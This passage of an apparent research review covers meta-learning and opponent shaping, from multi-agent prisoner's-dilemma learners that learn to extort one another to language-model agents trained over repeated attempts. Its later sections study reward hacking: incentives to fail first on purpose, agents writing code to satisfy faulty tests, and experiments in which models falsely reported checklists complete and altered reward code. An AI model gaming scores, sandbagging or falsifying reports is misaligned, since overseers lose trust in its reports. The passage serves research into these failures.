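The left-hand term is the naive learner's gradient. The right-hand term multiplies how much player 1 would gain from a change in the opponent's policy by how much player 1 can shift the opponent's next update towards that change. Computing the right-hand term exactly requires access to the opponent's policy.

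Foerster and colleagues changed the payoffs to −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. In 50 runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98, close to constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. Against a naive learner, LOLA earned −1.28 and its opponent earned −1.54.

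LOLA has an advantage over naive learners because its rule is built to influence them. Cooperation between two LOLA learners is harder to explain, because each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape its opponent without having to adapt to the opponent's shaping. This assumption can lead to very poor results in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that two LOLA learners averaged −85.96 in this game, as each went straight on to try to make the other swerve.

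Foerster and colleagues also tried a version of LOLA that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. It gained nothing against ordinary LOLA, but they still expected that someone could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than gradient-based methods do.

### The opponent's training run as one long game

Lu and colleagues did so with M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping). They treat the opponent's whole learning run as a game. Each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and the reward is that episode's return. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy, and M-FOS observes both policies before choosing again. An outer loop trains the network that makes these choices to maximise discounted reward over 100 episodes. M-FOS doesn't require access to the opponent's learning rule. The network can output a complete policy each time because a strategy that depends only on the previous round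 consists of five probabilities.

Lu and colleagues trained the network with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best candidates. They reported the better result against each opponent, but an appendix gives both sets. The scores below list M-FOS first and its opponent second, and use the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments. M-MAML learns only a good starting policy and then takes naive steps.

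| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.745 / −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84 / −1.52 | −0.67 / −1.86 |

The naive learner in the PPO run averaged less than −2, so it would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. Press and Dyson's extorter can't push an opponent below −2, but M-FOS did so by changing its policy as the opponent learned. It played something like tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative, then switched back and forth between extortion and plain defection faster than the naive learner could adapt with its small learning steps.

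To remove that lag, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that was given M-FOS's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion. Lu and colleagues expected M-FOS to gain an advantage, because they had set out to exploit other learners, but nobody had programmed the extortion strategy into it. As far as they knew, no learning algorithm had found the strategy before. The results against LOLA are less robust, because the PPO version of M-FOS cooperated with LOLA instead of exploiting it.

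When two M-FOS agents met, they averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat. This result depended on the training schedule. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent only against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with another M-FOS agent, because training two agents independently from the start is unstable and depends heavily on their starting points.

They also tested M-FOS in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. This looks more like extortion than guiding the partner "toward socially optimal cooperation", as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it. The PPO learner did learn to take more coins of its own colour, but the pair's combined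 score was only 19.64, compared with 41.12 for two M-FOS agents. The PPO learner also did much worse than it did against another PPO learner, where it averaged 4.25.

### Why cooperation needs naive learners

LOLA and M-FOS had produced cooperation between selfish learners, but it was unclear why. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues offered an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024, revised 2025). They call an agent *learning-aware* if its training covers several episodes during which others learn. Their payoffs are each 2 higher than LOLA's, so mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. In the simplest experiments, each policy consisted of five probabilities, and they could calculate its gradient exactly.

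Learning-aware agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when the agents started as pure defectors. In 64 runs, the final policies were close to Press and Dyson's strategies, while random policies were not.

Next, Meulemans and colleagues let two of these extorters train against each other, and both became cooperative. Under the extortion formula, a player facing a fixed extorter raises its own score by cooperating more. Each agent follows that incentive, so each trains the other to cooperate. Fixed extorters can't adapt this way, so they get stuck in mutual defection.

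Both pressures act at once in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents. When naive learners are present, agents can gain by influencing others, so they move away from constant defection. For example, a pure defector gains by sometimes cooperating after the other player has cooperated, because this rewards a naive learner for cooperating. Other learning-aware agents then push the resulting extorters towards cooperation. Mixed groups became reliably cooperative, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Agents in the all-learning-aware groups never see another agent learn during an episode or between the episodes they are scored on, so they get no evidence in training that their behaviour could make others more cooperative.

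Meulemans and colleagues call this "a surprising path to cooperation". They seem to have expected the extortion, which earlier work had found. They were surprised that the far-sighted agents cooperated only if short-sighted ones were present.

The same explanation applies to LOLA, which simulates a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's policy. With only a few steps of look-ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the opponent, so LOLA responds partly to a naive learner and partly to another extorter. With 20 steps, the resemblance disappears, and two LOLA learners try to extort each other and get little reward. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against one of the resulting policies, the policy extorted it.

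### Credit when the opponent learns from a batch

Exact gradients are available only in tiny games. In practice, a naive learner updates its policy after a batch of $B$ games played in parallel, so a single action affects the update only slightly, but the update affects all $B$ games that follow. Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, therefore credits an action in game $b$ with

$$\frac1B\,(\text{reward still to come in this episode of game } b)\;+\;\frac1B\sum_{b'=1}^{B}(\text{reward in later episodes of game } b')$$

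The M-FOS rule leaves out the first $1/B$, which gives the current episode $B$ times too much weight. Suppose that $B=16$ and that a cooperative move loses 1 point now but makes the opponent slightly more cooperative, which later gains 0.1 points in each of the 16 games. The move is worthwhile because the total gain of 1.6 points is more than the 1 point lost. COALA-PG gives the move a credit of $-1/16+0.1=0.0375$, while the M-FOS rule gives it $-1+0.1=-0.9$ and so discourages it.

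This difference mattered when Meulemans and colleagues replaced the five probabilities with a recurrent network that remembered 20 episodes of 10 rounds each. About three quarters of its opponents were naive learners, and the network had to infer from their play which kind it faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other but extorted naive learners, drawing them into cooperation in the early episodes and exploiting that cooperation towards the end. With the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

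The team also tried CleanUp-lite, in which two players harvest apples on a grid of 20 squares. Apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and each player can zap the other to freeze it for a few steps. The COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples to share. Extortion therefore doesn't always leave the other player worse off, although it did in the Coin Game.

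### Adaptation within a single game

All these methods separate a learner that updates quickly from one that observes it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues argued that one ordinary network can fill both roles. The network adapts within an episode through its memory, as the networks of Wang and colleagues do, and reinforcement learning updates its weights between episodes. Its in-context adaptation can then replace the naive learner's updates.

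Their agents played games of 100 rounds with the same payoffs as in Meulemans and colleagues' work. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a *tabular agent*, whose five probabilities of cooperating were random and fixed. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had. The objective was the ordinary return of one game, so no reward carried over to the next.

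Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), the standard algorithm that Wang and colleagues had used. The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and raises the probability of moves with better predicted results. PPI agents started from a network trained on 200,000 games between random tabular agents.

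Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents, and both ended in defection when Weis and colleagues removed either the tabular opponents or the uncertainty about who the opponent was. To remove the uncertainty, they gave agents a tabular opponent's probabilities at the start, or a signal that the opponent was a learner. Like the lamp that shows which option is better, this information removes the need to learn from the opponent's play. It also lets an agent treat other learners as a separate task, so this test is probably much like removing the tabular opponents. For PPI, removing those opponents also meant replacing the initial games with purely random moves, so that comparison changed two things at once.

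Weis and colleagues then tested their explanation one stage at a time, mainly with PPI:

1. **Varied opponents produce adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random tabular agents and then tested it against particular fixed strategies. Within a single game, it worked out how the opponent played and moved to the best response.
2. **Adaptation makes an agent open to extortion.** They froze the weights of the agent from stage 1 and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted during each game, and the new one learned to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms.
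3. **Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** They took two agents trained as in stage 2 and let them train against each other. The agents became more cooperative in the course of a game, and further training strengthened the change.
4. **A mixed population combines these pressures.** Tabular opponents keep the ability to adapt useful, and this ability leaves the agents open to influence from other learners. Partway through training, agents tried to extort each other early in a game and then became more cooperative.

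"Extortion" in stage 2 means taking the larger share, which may still be small. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. An A2C extorter earned about 1.25 against a frozen A2C agent, but its irregular play suggested a complicated strategy specific to that opponent. Stage 3 was also less reliable with A2C. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

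Weis and colleagues predicted the extortion from the earlier work and designed stage 2 to produce it. The result still contradicts an assumption behind much of meta-learning, that the ability to adapt quickly to a new task only benefits the learner. If the task includes another learner, the other learner can use that ability to control it.

### Beyond matrix games

In a game with two moves, a policy that remembers one round consists of five numbers, and M-FOS had access to all five of its opponent's numbers. The results have not always held in larger games. The M-FOS rule led to cooperation with five-number policies but to defection with recurrent networks. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found extortion-like policies in longer matrix games and in the Coin Game, but warned that quite simple shaping strategies can win the Coin Game. Success there is therefore weak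 evidence that a method will work in richer environments. Even in CleanUp-lite, naive learners learned too slowly from scratch, so for the mixed groups Meulemans and colleagues started them as copies of the trained agents.

Some evidence suggests that extortion works on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between human volunteers and programmed strategies. More than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion did better than a generous strategy only if the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they were playing against a computer. The programs were fixed, so the experiment did not test whether a learner could find the strategy.

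Batch size probably limits how far one learner can influence another's weights. With 16 parallel games, each game contributes a sixteenth of the opponent's update. A deployed system that learns from millions of interactions would hardly react to a single partner. In-context adaptation doesn't have this limit, because the agent responds to its current partner within a single game. Weis and colleagues' mechanism therefore seems more relevant to large language models than the earlier ones, though their network had only 128 memory units and played only the prisoner's dilemma. Language models do adapt to their context, and methods such as MAGE already train them against opponents.

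## 2024 to 2026: language models trained or run over several attempts

A large language model can adapt to a task while its weights stay fixed, as the recurrent networks of 2016 did. What it has learned about the task so far is in its context, the text it receives before each reply. When the model plays a game or uses a website, a program describes the situation in the context, reads an action from the reply and adds the result to the context. If the attempt fails, the program can restart the task and keep the full record of the failed attempt, a note the model wrote about its mistakes, or the files it saved.

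Language models don't necessarily benefit from reflecting on their failed attempts. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 12.9% of a set of Sokoban puzzles within three separate attempts, and 12.1% when it wrote a reflection after each failure and read it before trying again. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, where they introduce LaMer, a method intended to train models to learn from earlier attempts.

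### LaMer

LaMer applies the idea behind RL² to a language model. Each trial has up to three episodes of the same task, all from the same starting position, and ends once an episode succeeds. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection with a plan for the next attempt, and the program adds the reflection and the record of the episode to the context. The outer loop trains the model's reflections as well as its moves, and credits each reflection with the reward from the next episode.

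An action at step $t$ of episode $n$ receives the credit

$$\sum_{l=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,l-t}\,r^{(n)}_l\;+\;\sum_{m=n+1}^{3}\beta^{\,m-n}\,G^{(m)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step, $\beta$ the discount per episode and $G^{(m)}$ the return of episode $m$. Unlike the single per-step discount in RL², the separate $\beta$ gives the next episode a weight that doesn't depend on how long this one lasts. Jiang and colleagues normally set $\beta$ to 0.6.

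LaMer was compared with GiGPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. GiGPO trained on 24 independent attempts per task and LaMer on eight trials of three attempts each, so both used the same number of attempts for each update. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another. The test tasks were Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; Minesweeper, on a board of 36 squares with three hidden mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a description.

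| Task | Training | Solved at first attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Some of the gap arises because the GiGPO agents in this table began every attempt with no memory of the last one. When Jiang and colleagues gave them the records and reflections too, their success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in Minesweeper, and fell slightly in Webshop. LaMer was still well ahead in all three.

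The agents also differed in how much their attempts varied. Jiang and colleagues sampled several attempts at each task, grouped the identical ones and measured how evenly the attempts were spread over the groups. The untrained model varied most but rarely succeeded. GiGPO made the model's attempts much less varied, so a second attempt often repeated the first. LaMer kept more of the original variety than GiGPO did.

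LaMer's standard context holds both the full records and the reflections, but the agents did better with the reflections alone, solving 80.5% of Minesweeper boards instead of 74.4%. With the records alone, they solved 69.5%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that short reflections give clearer guidance than long records.

### What LaMer's objective rewards

In LaMer, only success earns a reward, and the trial ends when the agent succeeds. If we ignore the discount within an episode, a reward of 1 (Jiang and colleagues used 10, which doesn't affect the argument) is worth 1 at the first attempt, 0.6 at the second and 0.36 at the third. An agent that can succeed now therefore never gains by failing on purpose.

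An agent can gain by accepting a lower chance of success now if what it learns makes later success likely enough. Suppose the value of success is multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt after the first. Three independent attempts with a 40% chance each are then worth $0.4+0.6\times0.24+0.36\times0.144=0.596$. Spending the first attempt entirely on exploring, followed by certain success at the second, is worth almost the same, 0.6. An agent with a better than 40% chance without exploring should not give up its whole first attempt, though taking some risks in it may still be worthwhile.

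The results in Minesweeper fit this calculation. LaMer's first attempts succeeded 7.9 percentage points less often than GiGPO's, but its agent scored higher on LaMer's own objective, with $0.441+0.6\times0.223+0.36\times0.080=0.60$ against 0.54. With $\beta$ below about 0.36, the GiGPO agent would have scored higher. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, LaMer's first attempts were no worse than GiGPO's.

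LaMer doesn't always do worse on the first attempt. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the Minesweeper experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt, by 47.7% to 39.1%. But testing the two Qwen agents on a single attempt at Minesweeper or Webshop would have favoured the one that does worse over three attempts.

### Paying for improvement

Some designers reward a model for doing better than it did before. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) does this because models can make their answers worse when they try to correct them. In its setup, a model answers a maths problem, reads a prompt suggesting that there might be an error, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of first answers right but only 41.4% of second ones. It changed 4.6%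 of its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

Training on examples of successful corrections didn't help much. After one version of this training, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can have the same problem, since a model that is right the first time and repeats its answer earns full reward for both attempts.

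The method, SCoRe, trains the model in two stages. The first stage trains the second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. The second stage trains both, with a bonus for improving from the first to the second. On the maths problems, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second answers in the original model but rose by 4.4 points after SCoRe training, a difference of 15.6 points.

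A bonus of this kind can create an incentive that LaMer doesn't have. Suppose that each right answer earns 1 and that the bonus is twice the change from the first answer to the second:

| First answer, second answer | LaMer's rule (stop at first success) | Both answers plus bonus | Last answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 (stops after the first) | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
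| Right, wrong | 1 (stops after the first) | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the bonus is larger than the change in score between the two answers, a model earns more reward by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it than by being right twice. A model that knows the answer could therefore increase its reward by withholding it on the first attempt.

Whether training teaches a model to fail first depends on how it assigns credit. According to an appendix, Kumar and colleagues used only immediate rewards, which amounts to a discount factor of zero between the two answers. The first answer therefore gets no credit for a bonus that arrives with the second. In the terms Krueger and colleagues introduced, the incentive to fail first is present but hidden. Carrying credit across the two answers, as LaMer does to teach exploration, could reveal it without changing the reward.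 Choosing among trained models by how much they improved could also reveal it, because a model with poor first answers has more room for improvement. Kumar and colleagues report the accuracy of each answer as well as the difference, which would expose a model that had learned to start badly.

### MAGE and the final episode

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, use improvement in place of the ordinary reward instead of adding it on top. If $R_n$ is the reward of episode $n$ and $R_0=0$, their agent receives $R_n-R_{n-1}$ at the end of each episode. Over three episodes these differences add up to

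$$(R_1-0)+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

so that only the last episode counts, as in $J_{\text{last}}$. Failing first brings no profit, because whatever the agent gains by recovering it has already lost by failing. In the experiments, however, Yang and colleagues also used an episode discount of 0.6. If it works as in LaMer, the sum becomes $0.4R_1+0.24R_2+0.36R_3$, and the early episodes matter after all, though less than they would if the agent received $R_n$ itself.

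Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three of the kinds of task that LaMer had used, plus noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. In these last two, the agent played three episodes against the same opponent without being told which one it was. Some opponents searched for good moves, some had fixed habits and others played at random. They call this population-based training, but the opponents are a varied set of fixed programs that are never copied or replaced. The agent can exploit these opponents' habits, but because they don't learn, it cannot shape their behaviour as M-FOS did with its opponents.

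At noughts and crosses, MAGE's agent had a success rate of 67.2% against an opponent that used search, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. An agent trained against only one opponent did slightly better against that opponent but took longer to adapt to a stronger one. At poker, MAGE and GiGPO both reached 65.6%, which Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical limit, although GiGPO was not trained across episodes.

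MAGE's agents often started poorly. In Sokoban, success rose from 40.6% at the first attempt to 77.3%. Yang and colleagues expected the poor start, since their objective gives the agent little incentive to do well early, and they ask readers to judge the agent from the third episode on. A task counts as solved in these figures if any attempt so far has succeeded, so the success rate cannot fall, and it would rise even for an agent that learned nothing. The comparison with other agents is therefore more informative than the rise.

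Yang and colleagues report that an agent with LaMer's kind of reward improved by only about 0.8 points over its attempts at Webshop. In Jiang and colleagues' own test, LaMer improved by 21.3 points. The two teams used the same base model and the same discount, but their tests differed in other ways, including that Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before each move. Neither result is much evidence about which reward is better in general.

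### Notes for the next task

In LaMer and MAGE, the agent repeats one task. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains models to handle many different tasks in the same setting, as an assistant would if it worked for one company for months. After each task, the model rewrites a "hint", a piece of text that it will see in the next task.

Their simplest environment is a frozen lake that the agent has to cross without falling into a hole. The agent moves by choosing one of four numbers, each of which stands for a direction. The assignment of numbers to directions is random but stays fixed within an environment. If there are holes on three sides of the starting square, an agent that doesn't know the assignment has a 75% chance of failing on its first move. An agent that has worked it out should write it into the hint.

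Training used sequences of four tasks. The credit for each attempt was the average reward from that task and all later ones in the sequence:

$$\frac{1}{4-j}\sum_{l=j}^{3} r_l$$

for tasks numbered $j=0$ to $3$. Suppose that testing the directions costs the agent 0.3 in the first task but gains it 0.15 in each of the other three. The total is 0.15, so the training encourages it. The hint has no reward of its own, apart from small ones for format and length, and earns credit through the tasks that come after it. When Chen and colleagues gave every attempt the same credit instead, based on the total for the whole sequence, training on the frozen lake didn't work.

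Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% on first tasks and from 28% to 76% on fourth tasks. The benefit of having seen three earlier tasks thus grew from 10 to 31 percentage points. The agent can't know the code in advance, which limits its success on the first task however skilled it is, so the growing gap is good evidence that the hints carried useful information.

Chen and colleagues chose such environments deliberately. They warn that training may turn into ordinary training on separate tasks if an agent can solve every task from scratch. The same condition determined whether Yin and colleagues' networks adapted or memorised.

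The trained model also did better in two environments it hadn't trained on: a crafting game modelled on Alchemy and a simulated computer terminal. But in the terminal it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little to do with each other. The model must have gained something other than the ability to carry hints from one task to the next, and Chen and colleagues don't know exactly what.

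They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on harder problems, including finding low-cost routes across a grid whose costs are unknown at first. Before training, the model did worse on later grid tasks than on the first one, because its own hints and the costs it had uncovered hurt its performance. Training reversed this, so information from earlier tasks can harm a model that hasn't learned how to use it.

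### Models that became too greedy

A language model trained to explore may also end up exploring less. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on five-armed bandit problems. Each training game had 50 pulls. Before each pull, the model saw how often it had pulled each arm and that arm's average result, then reasoned in writing and chose an arm.

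They tried four kinds of training. Three used reinforcement learning, in which the model earned one of these rewards:

- the payout of the arm it pulled;
- a less noisy score, from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best, based on the arms' true averages;
- 1 if it chose the arm that UCB would have chosen, and 0 otherwise.

The fourth was supervised training on 32,000 worked examples of UCB's calculations. UCB, one of the standard methods that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, picks the arm with the highest value of

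$$Q(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the arm's average payout so far, $N(a)$ the number of times it has been pulled, $t$ the number of pulls in total and $C$ a constant, here 0.5. The second term grows slowly for an arm that nobody pulls, so UCB eventually returns to every arm, however badly it started.

On the usual measure, lost reward, the trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in games six times as long as those in training. The models trained by reinforcement learning also did better than the supervised ones when the type of payout changed.

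But the trained models were more likely than the originals to fail early and badly by abandoning the best arm after a few poor results and never returning to it. If an arm has an average reward of 1 and the amount of noise used in one of the training sets, a single pull will give −0.25 or less about one time in ten. UCB will try the arm again at some point, but a greedy player may not. In most games, not returning to an arm does no harm, and the greedy player avoids the pulls that UCB makes on bad arms, so its average looks good.

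The models trained to copy UCB's choices often earned more than UCB, by using variants that could drop an arm after disappointing results. One plausible reason is that UCB picks the arm with the best average most of the time, so a model rewarded for agreeing with UCB can do so on most pulls without learning to return occasionally to a neglected arm.

These models had found a strategy that does well on average over the horizon they were trained for but leads to some very bad games, so an engineer who looked only at average reward would have seen an improvement. The RL² agents that Norman and Clune tested, by contrast, had settled for a strategy that does badly on average.

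### When state persists

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several things that can persist from one of an agent's jobs to the next, including the conversation, memories of earlier events, reusable skills, changes to the environment, and the agent's authority, such as credentials that still work after the job is done. It treats lasting permissions as a different kind of risk from lasting memory.

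In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience helps agents that do machine learning research. They ran five agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on sequences of three to five related problems, normally with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from one problem to the next, while the other started afresh on each problem. The agents had no training specifically for this test.

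All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their state. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the persistent copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than their fresh copies. Most of the advantage came from producing a first working solution quickly. Once Qin and colleagues corrected for how soon that solution arrived and how good it was, keeping state did not make any of the agents better at improving on it.

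In one sequence of forecasting problems, Qin and colleagues also replaced the saved state with cards on which the agents had noted their findings. Some agents got cards from earlier problems in the sequence, and others got cards from an unrelated sequence. With relevant cards, GPT-5.4's first solution was 5.9 points better, but its search over the whole period was less efficient. The same happened with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reverse with Sonnet 4.6. In the logs, they found agents that applied an earlier lesson too broadly, and one that stuck to a weaker type of model because a very specific card had pointed to it. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences between agents may be chance, but the early lead and its later disappearance are clear.

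Clearing an agent's state partway through a task can help or hurt. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, wiping the agent's code environment once during the task raised accuracy on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and lowered it where it had been doing well. A wipe plausibly removes accumulated errors along with useful work. But some of the effect may be an artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the same scores they used as the baseline. An agent that had been unlucky on a task would tend to do better the second time even without a wipe.

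An agent can also come to depend on whether its state persists. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of another model solving problems by writing Python code. They used two sets of examples covering the same problems, one in which variables persisted between turns and one in which the system wiped them after every turn. The training was imitation learning, not reinforcement learning.

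The main problem was to inspect items with hidden properties and pack the most valuable selection under a weight limit. May and colleagues tested each agent under both conditions, with a limit on how many tools it could call per turn. The scores are fractions of the best possible value:

| Trained with | Tested with | Up to 80 calls per turn | Up to 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting variables | Lasting variables | 0.77 | 0.66 |
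| Lasting variables | Wiped variables | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Wiped variables | Wiped variables | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Wiped variables | Lasting variables | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With a limit of 80 calls per turn, the agent that had learned to rely on its variables could inspect everything again in one turn after each wipe, though it lost some quality and used 4.4 times as much text. With a limit of 25, the agent ran out of calls before it finished inspecting, the wipe erased its partial list, and it started again from the top. It averaged 681 inspections per problem but saw only about 26 different items, and it ran out of turns on 23 of 25 problems.

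The last row is harder to explain, because the agent trained without lasting variables did worse when it had them, although they should be an advantage. May and colleagues changed the instructions and examples in the prompt along with the variables, so the unfamiliar prompt may be partly responsible. Both agents had learned to solve the problem under particular conditions, and testing them only under those conditions would not have revealed this dependence.

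State can leak between training episodes that are supposed to be separate. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents to operate phones. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so after each episode the system usually just returns to the home screen. Files and clipboard contents may carry over, and nobody can undo a social media post from the phone. The paper presents this as useful preparation for real use, but the system still resets the phones fully from time to time, because leftovers from earlier episodes could otherwise make a limited set of tasks trivial.

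As in the past-self game, an outer loop that kept the agents with the best record on their own phones could favour those that happen to leave the phone in a convenient state.

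## 2024 to 2026: flawed scores, repeated feedback and agents that revise themselves

LaMer and similar methods teach a model to use a failed attempt to do better at the next one. This helps as long as the score measures what its designers want. If the score is flawed, the same ability can help the model find the flaw, because each result gives it information about the scorer as well as the task.

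Suppose a programming agent submits a solution that it is 90% sure is right, and the tests reject it. Beforehand, the agent gave a 5% probability to the tests being faulty in a way that makes them reject any correct solution. Assume that faulty tests would also reject a wrong solution. The probability that the tests are faulty is now

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.10}\approx0.34$$

After a rejection, the probability that the scorer is faulty is 0.12 for an agent that was only 60% sure of its solution and 0.84 for one that was 99% sure. A more capable agent can therefore infer more about the scorer from the same rejection, because it has better grounds to trust its own work. It could then report the fault, which earns nothing if only the score counts, or write code that satisfies the faulty test.

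Repeated attempts also make finding an exploit more likely, even without any learning. If a single attempt finds an exploit with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts find it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. To show that feedback made a difference, an experiment has to find a success rate above that figure.

### A checklist that only a false report could pass

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with four OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. They adapted five tasks from earlier work by Denison and colleagues. The first task gave a high score for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and the second for overrating a user's weak poems. The third and fourth asked the model to confirm that a checklist was complete before an expensive training run, although some items were unfinished. The fifth asked a question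 that the model could not answer from the available files. Their folder also held a mock version of the code that computed the model's reward.

According to the instructions, helpful, correct and harmless answers would score highest, but in the checklist tasks a truthful report scored −1 and a false one scored 1. The first low score was therefore evidence that the instructions misdescribed the scoring. After each failure, the model received its reward, wrote a reflection on how to improve, and tried again with all of this still in its context. The series ended once an attempt scored high enough.

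In the harder checklist task, single attempts without feedback almost never led to a false report. The rate was 1.1% for o1-mini and 0.2% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini made no false reports in 10,240 attempts. With feedback, GPT-4o mini made a false report in 2% of series, and the rate for the other models rose to as much as 97%. Extra attempts alone can't explain GPT-4o mini's 2%. Given zero cases in 10,240 attempts, its true rate without feedback is probably below about 0.03%, and at that rate ten independent attempts would produce a false report less than 0.3% of the time. The more capable models also needed fewer reflections, which fits the calculation above, though they may have been better at working out what would score well.

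Only gaming earned a high score in these tasks, so these rates don't measure how often the models would cheat when honest work could also succeed. A series of attempts also counted as gaming if any one attempt gamed the task. Some models tried to finish the missing items, even though the instructions said it was too late. Feedback alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to alter the reward code in the fifth task.

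OpenAI had trained these models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and nobody had used meta-reinforcement learning to train them to exploit scores over several attempts. This part of the experiment also had no outer loop to select for false reports. The models produced them because they had a general ability to learn from their context and the score favoured such reports. The behaviour therefore doesn't require meta-reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show what meta-reinforcement learning would add, but LaMer and MAGE directly train the ability to learn from context, so with a flawed score they might well strengthen the behaviour.

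### Training on what the feedback uncovered

McKee-Reid and colleagues then added an outer loop called expert iteration. They collected attempts by GPT-4o mini, kept those that scored above a threshold, and fine-tuned the model on them before moving to the next task. One version collected single attempts, while the other allowed up to five attempts with feedback and kept only the successful one. Both versions were allowed to generate the same amount of text. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models from both on single attempts without feedback.

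With single attempts, two of three runs stopped after the second task because the model found too few high-scoring examples to continue. The third went through all four training tasks, but the model never altered the reward code. With feedback, the fine-tuned model altered it in two of three runs, though very rarely. Fine-tuning could thus lead the model to use, on its first attempt, a strategy it had originally needed feedback to find.

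Here the outer loop did select for gaming, since only gaming could pass the threshold. It selected from the base model's attempts, and the feedback changed which attempts were available. The training examples did not include altering the reward code, so the model generalised to this from milder forms of gaming. The difference between the methods is suggestive at best, because the experiment used one small model and three runs per method.

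### An author and a judge with the same blind spots

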